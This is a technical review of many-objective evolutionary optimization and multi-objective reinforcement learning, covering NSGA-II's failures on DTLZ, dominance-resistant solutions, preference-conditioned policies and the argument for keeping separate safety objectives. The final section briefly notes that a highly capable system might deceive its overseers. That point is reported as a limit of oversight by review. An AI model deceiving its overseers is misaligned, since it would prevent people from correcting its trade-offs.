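In their 2008 review, Ishibuchi and colleagues ran NSGA-II for 100,000 generations on 500-item knapsack problems with two, four, six and eight maximized objectives. These problems don't use the DTLZ formulas, so the peculiarities of DTLZ can't explain the results.

With four objectives, non-dominated solutions made up more than half of the merged pool of parents and children after about 50 generations, compared with about 20% of a random sample. Ishibuchi and colleagues recorded the highest total of objective values in each generation to see how close the search came to the middle of the front. This total rose and then fell with four and six objectives, but not with two. With eight, it rose very slowly. NSGA-II made rapid progress only while less than half of the pool was non-dominated.

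This is what one would expect if the number of objectives causes the difficulty. If an item's values on different objectives are unrelated, swapping one item for another raises every total with probability 1/4 for two objectives and 1/256 for eight. Adding the sum of all the objectives to each objective clearly improved progress towards the front but made the solutions less diverse.

A large number of objectives is not enough to make NSGA-II fail, because its performance also depends on how correlated the objectives are. Ishibuchi and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which NSGA-II worked well on knapsack problems with highly correlated objectives and badly on those with uncorrelated ones. Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues report in *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* that NSGA-II even beat MOEA/D and HypE when there were eight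 to ten strongly correlated objectives.

### The chance of finding an improvement

Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011), in *On the influence of the number of objectives*, argue that counting the non-dominated solutions in a population can be misleading. They prefer to consider how likely the search is to improve the population, which depends partly on the size of the descent cones, the sets of directions in which a small change improves every objective.

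For a general class of unimodal problems, which have no inferior local optima to trap a search, they conjecture that an extra objective makes the problem harder, but not by enough to matter in practice. They support this with some experiments.

Moves that improve every objective can remain common even when there are many objectives. Suppose a company has to place a depot on a flat plain, and the objectives to minimize are its distances to m customers, who all live within 1 km of a town centre. When the depot is 10 km from the centre, all the customers lie in nearly the same direction, so at least 47% of small moves bring it closer to every one of them, however many there are. The figure is at least 33% at 2 km and at least 14% at 1.1 km. If ten objectives each had an independent 50% chance of improving, only 0.1% of moves would improve them all.

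Every depot location inside the polygon formed by the outermost customers is Pareto optimal, because no move from there brings the depot closer to all of them. A population of entirely non-dominated solutions may therefore have already reached the Pareto front. Ishibuchi and colleagues cite Schütze and colleagues' paper as evidence that NSGA-II can work well on many-objective distance problems of this kind.

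The depot is easy to place because the same moves improve all the objectives until the search is almost finished. This isn't true of knapsack problems with independent values, so the conjecture is compatible with NSGA-II's failure on them.

### One added objective can help or hurt

Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, proved that an extra objective can make the same problem either much easier or much harder. Their problem has strings of n bits and one score to maximize:

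- The string of all 1s is the best and scores n + 2.
- Any other string made of 1s followed by 0s, such as 11000, scores n + 1. These strings form a path that leads to the best one.
- Every other string scores its number of 0s.

The search flips each bit with probability 1/n and accepts a child that is no worse than its parent. Counting 0s leads it to the end of the path farthest from the best string. Since all the strings on the path tie, it then moves back and forth at random and needs on the order of n³ steps to reach the best string.

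If the number of 1s becomes a second objective, each string on the path dominates the ones behind it, and the expected time falls to at most order n² log n. If the second objective is the number of 0s instead, dominance drives the search back along the path. The search can then reach the best string only by flipping at least a third of the bits at once, which almost always takes exponential time. With 30 bits, the chance of flipping ten particular bits and no others is about 1 in 10^15.

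Both versions have two objectives, so the difference between them can't come from the number of objectives. Brockhoff and colleagues also combined two path problems that have their best strings at opposite ends. Each problem takes order n³ steps to solve alone, but solving both together takes at most order n² log n steps.

The first speed-up depends on ties, because the strings on the path all had the same original score. Without ties, an added objective can only remove dominance relations. Removing them can still help if they were leading the search away from the front. These proofs cover only the change from one objective to two, so they show that adding objectives doesn't necessarily make a problem harder, but not what usually happens with ten.

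### NSGA-II on 18 types of problem

In their 2020 comparison, Ishibuchi and colleagues tested NSGA-II on a much wider range of problems than usual. They combined three properties:

- **Outline of the front:** triangular or upside-down triangular.
- **Curvature:** flat, curving away from the ideal point as in DTLZ2, or bulging towards it.
- **Shape of the feasible region:** as solutions approach the front, the range of available trade-offs narrows (as in DTLZ), stays the same (as in WFG) or widens (as in negated DTLZ).

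This gives 18 types, nine of which had not appeared in earlier studies. All the objectives are minimized. The study compared NSGA-II with four decomposition-based algorithms, MOEA/D with PBI, NSGA-III, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA. With ten objectives, each algorithm had about 275 solutions and 1,000 generations, and the table gives average hypervolumes over 51 runs. Each cell shows the result for NSGA-II first, then the best result among the other four.

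| Front | Narrowing region | Constant region | Widening region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, flat | 0 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| Triangular, curving away | 0 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 17.6 |
| Triangular, bulging towards | 0 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| Upside-down, flat | 0.0031 / 0.0018 | 0.0034 / 0.0018 | 0.0036 / 0.0017 |
| Upside-down, curving away | 0.00096 / 0.00022 | 0.00095 / 0.00022 | 0.00087 / 0.00040 |
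| Upside-down, bulging towards | 0.036 / 0.068 | 0.051 / 0.070 | 0.066 / 0.061 |

NSGA-II failed completely on three types of problem, all with a triangular front and a narrowing region. DTLZ1 to DTLZ4 belong to these types. It outperformed all four other algorithms on nine types: seven with upside-down fronts, and the two with a triangular front that bulges towards the ideal point and a constant or widening region. It also performed best on the same nine types with eight objectives.

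The three failures come from how distance from the front affects the objectives. Suppose a solution at a corner of the front scores 0 on nine objectives and 1 on the tenth, and is then moved to a distance of 1,000. DTLZ multiplies each score by one plus the distance, so the nine zeros stay at zero and the tenth score becomes 1,001. To dominate this solution, another would have to match all nine zeros. WFG adds the distance to every score, so the solution scores at least 1,000 on every objective, and any solution near the front dominates it.

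Each corner of an upside-down front has a zero on only one objective. Ishibuchi and colleagues conclude that problems with such fronts have no resistant solutions. Strictly, a dominating solution must still match that one zero, but this is far easier than matching nine zeros.

To test the explanation, they added a small multiple of the distance to every objective of the flat triangular problem with the narrowing region. Without this addition, NSGA-II ended further from the front than random search. Even a small multiple brought NSGA-II much closer, although the problem still had eight or ten objectives.

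NSGA-II's nine wins are weaker evidence in its favor than they appear. Its four rivals were at a disadvantage on seven of the nine types, because the usual reference directions suit upside-down fronts badly. None of the 275 directions meets the flat upside-down front, and NSGA-II won there with less than a tenth of the hypervolume that complete coverage would give (about 0.038). No set of 275 solutions could cover that front completely, but beating rivals that used unsuitable directions doesn't show that NSGA-II represented it well. On the two triangular types that NSGA-II won, its lead over NSGA-III is too small to appear in the rounded figures.

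The number of types on which NSGA-II was best also depends on the measure. It was best on five by hypervolume with the reference point at 1.1 instead of 1.33, six by IGD, and eight by IGD+.

NSGA-II's solutions were further from the front than those of all four other algorithms on 16 of the 18 problem types. On problems with a flat upside-down front and a widening region, their average distance from the front was 70, while MOEA/D's was zero to three decimal places. NSGA-II still had about five times MOEA/D's hypervolume there, because its solutions were more varied. Its wins therefore show that NSGA-II can beat these algorithms on overall score, but not that Pareto dominance is good at bringing solutions to the front.

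Dominance-based search also progresses more easily on all 18 types than it would on many real problems, because the types share DTLZ's separate distance variables, which improve or worsen every objective together.

### Widening and removing the resistant regions of DTLZ

In *Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions* (2020), Ishibuchi and colleagues varied the size of the resistant regions directly. If any m − 1 of a solution's m objectives summed to less than a threshold ε, they set all m objectives to 10,000. This removes the region around each axis and leaves a flat boundary parallel to it. A solution on that boundary can be dominated only by a solution with the same values on those m − 1 objectives, so raising ε widens the resistant region.

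The table shows NSGA-II's average hypervolume over 51 runs, with MOEA/D using PBI for comparison.

| Problem | NSGA-II, original | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | MOEA/D, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1, m = 3 | 1.028 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.864 |
| DTLZ2, m = 3 | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.614 | 0.568 | 0.678 |
| DTLZ3, m = 3 | 0.641 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.671 |
| DTLZ1, m = 5 | 1.761 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.063 |
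| DTLZ2, m = 5 | 1.634 | 1.394 | 1.182 | 0.568 | 1.856 |
| DTLZ3, m = 5 | 1.643 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.853 |

A change affecting a thousandth of the scale made NSGA-II fail on DTLZ1 and DTLZ3 with only three objectives. The change did less harm on DTLZ2, probably because solutions there can't get nearly as far from the front. With ten objectives, NSGA-II failed on all three problems even without the change. On the original DTLZ1, the objectives of its solutions added up to 432 on average, compared with 0.5 on the front and a worst possible total of 551.

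MOEA/D with the Tchebycheff function showed the opposite pattern. With three objectives and ε = 0.001, its average total on DTLZ1 rose from 0.5 to 8, but with ten objectives it stayed at 0.5. Ishibuchi and colleagues explain that a resistant solution survives if a search direction runs almost parallel to an axis, and no search direction did with eight or ten objectives.

They then tried to remove the harm without changing the number of objectives. They replaced each objective with a blend of itself and the mean of all the objectives, ran NSGA-II on the blends, and measured the hypervolume on the original objectives. The results with ten objectives are below.

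| Algorithm | DTLZ1 | DTLZ2 | DTLZ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, no blending | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| NSGA-II, 1% mean | 17.40 | 14.75 | 8.70 |
| NSGA-II, 10% mean | 17.74 | 17.52 | 17.52 |
| NSGA-II, 50% mean | 17.76 | 15.56 | 7.22 |
| NSGA-III | 17.74 | 17.63 | 17.56 |
| MOEA/D with PBI | 17.76 | 17.68 | 17.49 |

With 10% of the mean, NSGA-II almost matched the algorithms designed to replace it, but with 50% it lost too much diversity on DTLZ2 and DTLZ3.

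A 1% blend raised the hypervolume on DTLZ1 from zero to 98% of the best result, though it barely strengthened dominance. Supporters of the first view could object that blending makes the objectives more correlated, which strengthens dominance generally. But a 1% blend is equivalent to α-domination with an exchange rate of about 0.001. For independent, normally distributed scores, this raises the share of random pairs that dominance can rank only from 0.20% to 0.21%.

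The blend works by penalizing resistant solutions. If a solution scores 500 on one objective and 0 on the other nine, its mean is 50, and a 1% blend raises each zero to 0.5. No score on DTLZ1's front exceeds 0.5, so every solution on the front dominates the resistant one after blending. This is strong evidence that resistant solutions, rather than the general weakness of dominance, cause NSGA-II's failure on DTLZ.

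### A test problem without a distance function

Ishibuchi and colleagues conclude that DTLZ is unsuitable for testing many-objective algorithms. Its resistant regions make it unfairly hard for NSGA-II, but it is too easy for an algorithm that can ignore those regions. All the objectives share one distance function, so reaching the front is a single-objective problem however many objectives there are. Once a search has found one Pareto-optimal solution, it can produce all the others by changing the position variables.

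They therefore designed a problem with one variable x_i per objective, between 0 and 100, and minimized

f_i = max(0, x_i − 0.1 · Σ x_j), summed over every j except i.

If the objectives add up to less than 1, they are all set to 10,000, so the front is the flat triangle where they add up to exactly 1. Each run lasted 1,000 generations per objective, about ten times as long as the DTLZ runs. The last column gives the average sum of the objectives in the final population.

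| Algorithm | Hypervolume, m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 | Total, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 1.004 | 2.053 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| NSGA-II, 10% mean | 1.016 | 2.089 | 9.862 | 17.70 | 1.9 |
| NSGA-III | 1.058 | 2.129 | 8.612 | 0 | 25.8 |
| MOEA/D, PBI | 1.052 | 2.129 | 9.592 | 0 | 51.6 |
| MOEA/D, Tchebycheff | 1.007 | 2.055 | 0.192 | 0 | 55.5 |
| MOEA/D, weighted sum | 0.271 | 1.161 | 8.658 | 17.44 | 1.0 |

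With ten objectives, only the blended NSGA-II and the weighted sum had a hypervolume above zero. The algorithms that had done well on DTLZ failed, which suggests that their success there came partly from the shared distance function.

This experiment seems to support the view that the number of objectives is to blame. Ishibuchi and colleagues say the results fit their argument that few changes count as improvements when there are many objectives. But the conflict between objectives also increases with m, because the researchers kept the factor at 0.1. With ten objectives, lowering one variable improves its own objective and makes the nine others slightly worse.

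Suppose all the objectives are above zero and every variable changes by an independent, normally distributed amount. With three objectives, the resulting changes in any two have a correlation of −0.19, well above the lowest possible value of −0.5. With ten, the correlation is −0.110, almost exactly the minimum of −0.111. The chance that a small change improves every objective falls from 8% to less than one in 100 billion. If the ten objectives were independent, it would be one in 1,024. A fairer test of the number alone would reduce the factor as objectives are added, to keep the degree of conflict similar.

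### Reaching the front, covering it and choosing from it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "hard" for different tasks. Ishibuchi and colleagues' 2008 review already distinguished three difficulties that arise as objectives are added: the search weakens, representing the front takes more solutions, and choosing one of them becomes harder.

On DTLZ problems, structure clearly explains the difficulty of reaching the front better than the number of objectives does, because NSGA-II recovers with all ten objectives still in place. But on knapsack problems with unrelated objectives, each additional objective makes improvements rarer. The number matters to the extent that the objectives respond differently to the same change, and the depot example shows that they may respond in nearly the same way until the search is almost over.

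Covering the front is a separate task. *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (Knowles and Corne, 2007) measures it as the fraction of the true front that random sampling finds. If every solution has different scores, the expected fraction doesn't depend on the number of objectives, because a random draw is equally likely to hit any solution. After as many draws as there are solutions, the expected fraction is about 63%. But if the front grows from 5% to 50% of all solutions, finding the same fraction of it means keeping ten times as many solutions.

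Every solution to OneMinMax is optimal, yet NSGA-II provably keeps losing parts of the front, so resistant solutions can't be the cause of all its failures. This doesn't rule out the structural view as a whole, because a better measure of crowding fixes the failure without removing any objectives. The better measure can't reduce the number of points on the front, which is 59,049 with 40 bits and ten objectives. But the size of the front also depends on structure, since ten objectives that mostly agree could have a front that is only a curve.

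The proof is also compatible with NSGA-II's nine wins, because those experiments compared the hypervolumes of sets of about 275 solutions, while the proof concerns whether a population with room for the entire front can hold every point on it.

None of these experiments or proofs involves anyone choosing a solution. If the delivery robot's ten-objective front were a curve from fast to safe, the operator would only have to choose a point along it. If all ten objectives conflicted independently, the operator would have nine such choices to make, and each could change the options available for the others.

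## Reinforcement learning with more than a few objectives

The delivery robot's policies take much longer to evaluate than bit strings or DTLZ solutions, because each score is an average over many deliveries. A run of NSGA-II with 100 policies and 1,000 generations tests 100,000 policies. At 100 deliveries per policy, that is ten million deliveries, and the averages would still be noisy. Reinforcement learning uses deliveries more efficiently because it calculates from the rewards how to adjust the policy, instead of changing it at random and testing the result.

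Most methods for several objectives choose a weight vector and train a policy to maximize the weighted sum of its expected returns. They don't compare policies by dominance, so incomparability can't stall training. On DTLZ2, the weighted sum found only the corners of the front. This weakness matters less for policies, because an operator can mix them to get intermediate trade-offs.

### Mixing policies

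Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose between policy A, which scores 9 on speed and 3 on clearance, and policy B, which scores 6 and 7. Its expected return is (7.5, 5). This mixture dominates a policy that scores (7, 5), although neither A nor B does. Varying the coin's bias can produce any point on the line between A and B, so the set of attainable expected returns is convex.

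*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a more general form of this result, for problems with finitely many states and actions where later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies obey linear constraints, and the returns are linear in them, so the attainable returns form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner is the return of a policy that never randomizes. Every Pareto-optimal return vector maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives, and a mixture of at most m corner policies can achieve it.

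Mixing policies improves only average scores. Choosing at random among the ten specialists from the hypervolume example gives an expected score of 0.9 on every objective, the same as the balanced policy, but each delivery still fails completely on one objective. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) give the example of a hydroelectric plant whose operator would reject any policy that might drain the reservoir, even if it were optimal on average. They therefore consider only policies that don't randomize. The front can then have concave parts, which weighted sums miss.

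Even on a convex front, a weighted sum usually selects a corner. Among A, B and their mixtures, it selects B when the weight on speed is below 4/7 and A when it is above. At exactly 4/7, they all tie. With equal weights and an ideal point of (9, 7), the Tchebycheff function instead selects the mixture that uses A 43% of the time, and this share rises smoothly with the weight on speed.

Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function and prove that each vector of positive weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal return vector. If every weight stays above some fixed minimum, small changes in the weights cause only proportionally small changes in the returns. This condition excludes a larger share of weight vectors as objectives are added. A minimum of 0.01 excludes 2% of them with two objectives but 61% with ten.

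### One network for many policies

Storing a separate network for every trade-off quickly becomes impractical. PG-MORL, an evolutionary method that does this, needs thousands of networks for three or more objectives, according to *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026). A preference-conditioned policy instead uses a single network that takes the weight vector as an input, as in Park and Sung's experiments. Training typically draws a new weight vector for each episode, here one delivery, and rewards the network according to those weights. The operator can later enter any weights without retraining. Janwani and colleagues' algorithm, MORLAX, uses a hypernetwork, which takes the weights as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network.

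*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for such policies, argues that they offer finer resolution than a fixed set of solutions because the network accepts any preference vector. But accepting a vector doesn't guarantee a good policy for it.

Reymond and colleagues condition their network on a desired return instead of on weights. After each episode, they record the state at every step, the action taken, the number of steps left and the return collected from then on. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. Setting higher target returns produces better episodes to learn from, and the algorithm keeps a varied selection of them. This method can reach concave parts of the front and uses one network for any number of objectives. But with ten objectives, the operator has to choose ten target returns that a single policy can achieve at once.

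### Covering the preference space

MORLAX draws weight vectors uniformly, so every mix of weights is equally likely. With m objectives, the smallest weight averages 1/m², which is 0.25 for two objectives and 0.01 for ten. A typical ten-objective draw therefore gives one objective almost no weight, but draws that put most of the weight on a single objective are rare.

To reach the extremes, MORLAX can reserve some of the vectors in each training round for the corners, where one objective has all the weight. Janwani and colleagues recommend at least eight vectors per round, with one for each corner. With six objectives, eight vectors would leave only two random draws. Corner vectors can also produce useless policies, such as a robot that saves energy by standing still.

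The sampled weight vectors also become sparse as objectives are added. If each episode uses one vector and lasts 1,000 steps, five million steps of training provide 5,000 vectors. These densely cover the line of possible weights for two objectives, but for nine they provide only about three levels in each of eight dimensions, so the network must generalize to most preferences without having trained on them. This is less reliable with weighted sums, because the best policy can change abruptly between two nearby vectors.

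### Checking whether the network follows the preferences

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard measures can miss a network that ignores or misreads the weights. Suppose a network has learned policies A and B but returns A whenever B would be better and B whenever A would be better. The set still has a hypervolume of 51 and an expected utility of 7.14, because the usual formula assumes that each operator gets the better policy. Operators using the network would get an average utility of only 5.36.

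Noise can also make a single policy look like a whole front. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe evaluations that collect the returns of individual episodes and keep the non-dominated ones. If luck affects each objective independently, 100 deliveries under one policy would give about five non-dominated return vectors with two objectives and 94 with ten. Averaging many deliveries for each weight vector prevents this but requires more deliveries.

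They propose measuring controllability by the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it. A negative correlation would expose the network that swaps A and B. The measure assumes that more weight on an objective should bring a higher return on it, which is true with two objectives but not always with more. For example, the four policies A (9, 3, 4), B (6, 7, 5), C (5, 6, 8) and D (4, 2, 9) are scored on speed, clearance and crossing safety. With weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the best policy is B, with a speed of 6. With weights of 0.45, 0 and 0.55, speed has more weight, but the best policy is D, with a speed of 4. A low correlation with ten objectives may therefore reflect changes in the other nine weights rather than a fault in the network.

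### A nine-objective building

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests D³PO, an algorithm that trains a single preference-conditioned network, on Building-9d, a control task with nine objectives, and on simulated robots with two or three. The table compares D³PO with the best result among the other methods that finished. The middle column gives the equal improvement on every objective, measured from the reference point, that would produce the same hypervolume gain.

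| Task | m | Gain in hypervolume | Equivalent gain per objective | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Hopper | 3 | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Ant | 2 | 146% | 57% | 84% |
| Ant | 3 | 238% | 50% | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 94% | 39% | 51% |
| Building-9d | 9 | 22% | 2% | 2% |

D³PO's advantage was smallest with nine objectives. Going from two objectives to three increased the gain in expected utility on Hopper but reduced it on Ant, so the table shows no consistent effect of the number of objectives. Building-9d, the nine-objective task, also differs from the robot tasks in other ways.

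The number of objectives may have had a clearer effect on computing time. PG-MORL and two other methods, MORL/D and PreCo, finished all the robot tasks in the table but didn't finish Building-9d within five days. PG-MORL trains many networks, and PreCo solves an optimization problem over the objectives' gradients at every update, so both could well slow down as objectives are added. But Building-9d may also take longer to simulate.

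Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier methods to conflicting learning signals. Their method, D³PO, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The difference is called the action's advantage. PPO limits each change by clipping, which stops adjusting an action's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%.

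Suppose an action has an advantage of +4 on speed and −3 on clearance, with equal weights. Earlier methods combine these into +0.5 before clipping. Ambadkar and colleagues report that such cancellation removed up to 50–65% of the total size of the advantages. Most of this cancellation is correct, because an operator who weights the two objectives equally does value the action at only +0.5. The order of weighting and clipping matters only once clipping takes effect.

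The order matters once the action's probability has risen by more than 20%. If the algorithm combines the advantages first, clipping stops the update. D³PO clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards, so the speed objective stops raising the probability while the clearance objective keeps lowering it. This adds a pull back towards the previous policy whenever the objectives disagree. If the signs of the advantages were independent, two objectives would disagree half the time, and at least two of nine would disagree 99.6% of the time.

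Removing this change reduced hypervolume on Humanoid from 376,000 to 150,000. Removing a second change, which encourages different behaviour for different weights, reduced it to 232,000. But all the removal experiments used two objectives, so they don't show which change helped with nine.

The amount of conflict also doesn't suggest that m is the cause. On both Building-9d and the Humanoid task, the gradients of two objectives (the directions of change that would improve each one fastest) often opposed each other in 30–55% of training steps. Two unrelated random directions would oppose each other half the time, so these figures don't establish strong conflict.

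### Six objectives on a humanoid robot

Janwani and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot, BRUCE, on six objectives: following the commanded movement of its body, following reference joint positions, swinging its arms, keeping them rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes on hardware that ran many simulations at once. They contrast this with the five days that AMOR, an earlier method, took on seven objectives, but AMOR was used with a different robot and task.

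They plotted 30,720 policies from the resulting network. A six-objective front can have five dimensions, so this number allows about eight levels per dimension. The experiment shows that training on six objectives can be fast, but it includes no competing method on the same task, so it gives little indication of how good the front is.

Two of the objectives, swinging the arms and keeping them rigid, are near opposites by design, but others were more compatible than they might seem. Among the policies that Janwani and colleagues compare, the one that swung its arms walked faster and used energy more efficiently than the one that kept them rigid.

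### Gradient conflict when rewards are added

Robot controllers are often trained on many reward terms with one fixed set of weights. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) tried to improve such controllers without mapping a Pareto front. Their method, GCR-PPO, computes a separate gradient for each reward term. When a term that regularizes the robot's style conflicts with the task, the method removes the conflicting part of the style term's gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the style gradient is (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the task. Removing the conflict changes the style gradient to (0, 1) and the sum to (1, 1).

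GCR-PPO achieved a higher average reward than ordinary PPO on ten of 13 standard robot tasks. The average improvement was 4.6%, measured relative to the midpoint of the two rewards. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. Improvement tended to be greater on tasks with a higher average number of conflicting pairs of reward terms (rank correlation 0.74).

That correlation can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the number of reward terms, because tasks with more terms have more pairs that can conflict. The task with the largest gain, 34%, averaged 30.7 conflicting pairs, which requires at least nine reward terms because eight form only 28 pairs.

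Munn and colleagues also tested a running task with up to four added objectives and a throwing task with up to six. The added objectives rewarded the robot for keeping quantities such as energy use and hip height within chosen ranges. GCR-PPO improved on PPO by 79.7% on running and 2.6% on throwing. Running averaged 4.1 pairs of conflicting objectives and throwing 1.2, so the size of the improvement tracks conflict better than it tracks the number of objectives.

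Within each task, however, improvement did not correlate significantly with conflict. Munn and colleagues explain that many of the combinations were impossible to satisfy, such as very low energy use with very long strides. Resolving conflicts without giving the task priority worked much less well, reducing the gain on running to 30.5% and making throwing 65% worse than with ordinary PPO.

This experiment came close to isolating the effect of m, the number of objectives. For each number of added objectives, Munn and colleagues drew 20 random subsets from the same pool. They report that PPO increasingly optimized only a single term as objectives were added, but they break down their results by objective and by conflict, not by number of objectives. A breakdown by number would need to score each objective separately, because each new term changes what the total reward measures. It would also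 need a control in which the added rewards nearly duplicate existing ones, to separate the effect of more objectives from the effect of more conflict.

Park and Sung's traffic simulation has sixteen objectives, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because its lanes probably had little independent conflict.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Incomparability also arises when people supply the training signal. Some robots and language models learn a reward from people's choices between two behaviours. The usual model of these choices assumes that people can always choose, and a common practice is to discard the pairs where they can't. The method in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people label a pair as incomparable and infers a separate reward for each objective.

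Their model gives each possible answer a score, and answers with higher scores are more likely. The score for preferring one behaviour is half the total of its advantages over the other. The score for calling them incomparable grows with how much those advantages vary between objectives, multiplied by a sensitivity γ. Suppose one behaviour is better by the same large amount on nine objectives and worse by that amount on the tenth. If γ is too small, the nine gains outvote the loss and the model predicts a clear preference. To predict incomparability whenever large differences conflict, γ must exceed

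(m − 2)√m / (4√(m − 1)).

This threshold is 0 for two objectives, 0.31 for three and 2.1 for ten. A sensitivity of 1 is enough for up to five objectives but not for six. As with α-domination, a setting that keeps any one objective from being outweighed by the others fails once there are enough of them.

People who judged strictly by dominance would also give less informative answers as objectives were added. With ten independent objectives, they would call almost every random pair of behaviours incomparable, without indicating which objectives favour which behaviour. Asking about each objective separately would provide this information but require ten judgements per pair.

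## Keeping many safety objectives separate

The operator of the delivery robot could add ten safety measures into one score or keep ten separate scores. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, point out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks for constraining AI differ, but all require decisions to be based on several factors that may conflict. The case for keeping the scores separate rests on three claims: a sum hides which harms were accepted in exchange for which gains, weights fixed in advance may be wrong, and separate scores let people revise the trade-off later.

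### What a sum hides

Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Policy G scores 1.0 on nine measures and 0 on the tenth, crossing safety. Policy H scores 0.85 on the nine and 0.9 on crossing safety. With equal weights, G's total is 9.0 and H's is 8.55, so a robot that fails completely at crossings ranks above one that does fairly well at everything. G's nine gains of 0.15 add up to more than its loss of 0.9 on crossing safety, just as gains accumulate under α-domination. With only six measures besides crossing safety, the two policies would tie.

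Readers can't detect the failure from the total, because a policy that scores 0.9 on all ten measures also totals 9.0. They could detect it if the ten scores were listed with the total. This argument therefore supports reporting the measures separately, but it doesn't show that training must keep them separate.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, want reviewers to be able to find out, after a bad outcome, which trade-off the system made and what would have happened under a different one. A system that has learned to predict only the total can't provide this information, because it has no separate estimate of crossing safety. A system that learned one estimate per measure could, even if its policy maximized their weighted sum.

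### Weights fixed in advance

H overtakes G once crossing safety has more than 1.5 times the weight of each other measure. An operator may be confident that crossings matter more than most things and still not know whether the right ratio is 1.4 or 1.6. Vamplew and colleagues argue that nobody should expect the people who specify rewards to get them right on the first try. Most engineers who build a self-driving car are not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for deploying it. Priorities are also likely to change while the system is in use.

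Engineers face the same difficulty in ordinary design work. *Problem discovery with many-objective visual analytics* (Woodruff and Simpson, 2016) calls misunderstanding the problem the natural state of affairs, and presents a case study of repeatedly correcting a formulation after seeing its results.

Reed's *Many-Objective Visual Analytics* compares three ways to formulate the design of a family of three light aircraft, with two, four and six seats. Each aircraft has nine performance figures, such as noise, purchase price and cruising speed. The first formulation combines the shortfalls from all the goals into one objective, and the second adds an objective for how much the three designs differ. The third has ten objectives: the worst value of each performance figure among the three aircraft, plus the difference between the designs.

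Optimizing a single objective produced one design, and optimizing two produced a curve of compromises. With ten objectives, the designers could first pick out the aircraft that were cheap to buy and run, then choose one that was also fast and aerodynamically efficient, without deciding beforehand how much speed was worth. The example shows that optimizing a single objective can miss attractive designs. Showing that late choices lead to better aircraft in general would require comparing design teams.

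Reed also appeals to Arrow's theorem, with performance criteria in place of voters. Under the theorem, no rule can combine several voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking without breaking at least one of a few reasonable conditions. But the theorem covers rules that use only the order of the options. A weighted sum also uses the size of the differences between them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as long as the measures share a meaningful scale. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) note in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives typically have no such scale, so a combined reward is sensitive to how each objective is scaled.

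### Revising the trade-off later

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of policies that includes an optimal one for each possible utility function. It then selects the policy that suits the current utility function and runs it. An overseer, either a person or another system, reviews the results after an incident or at a regular inspection. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can select another policy without retraining. If the estimated scores were wrong, the system needs more training, and if an objective was missing, someone has to change the system.

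With ten measures, the first step is unrealistic. Even a single network that accepts any weights must generalize to most of them without having trained on them, so a revised trade-off may well produce a poor policy. Keeping the measures separate still has a smaller benefit, because an operator who has all ten scores for every policy tested can rank those policies again under new weights. The operator couldn't do this with only the totals of 9.0 and 8.55.

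Separate estimates could also help a system recognize that it doesn't know which trade-off people want. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could leave the decision to a person or shut down safely. If there were no time for either, it would have to act and report its decision afterward for review. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable system might deceive its overseers, so this approach doesn't guarantee control.

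### What a single reward can express

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the paper that prompted this reply, proposes that maximizing a single reward may be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes to risk and feedback from people. Silver and colleagues consider multi-objective learning a specialized formulation, and say that solutions to specialized problems don't usually generalize. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one component.

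They also object that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every loss on the others. This is true of the whole ordering when scores vary continuously, but training only has to find the best policy. With finitely many states and actions, a weighted sum selects the same corner of the polytope of attainable returns as the priority ordering if each weight is large enough compared with the next. Silver and colleagues' claim about weighted combinations is therefore stronger than the objection implies, at least for people who care only about average returns.

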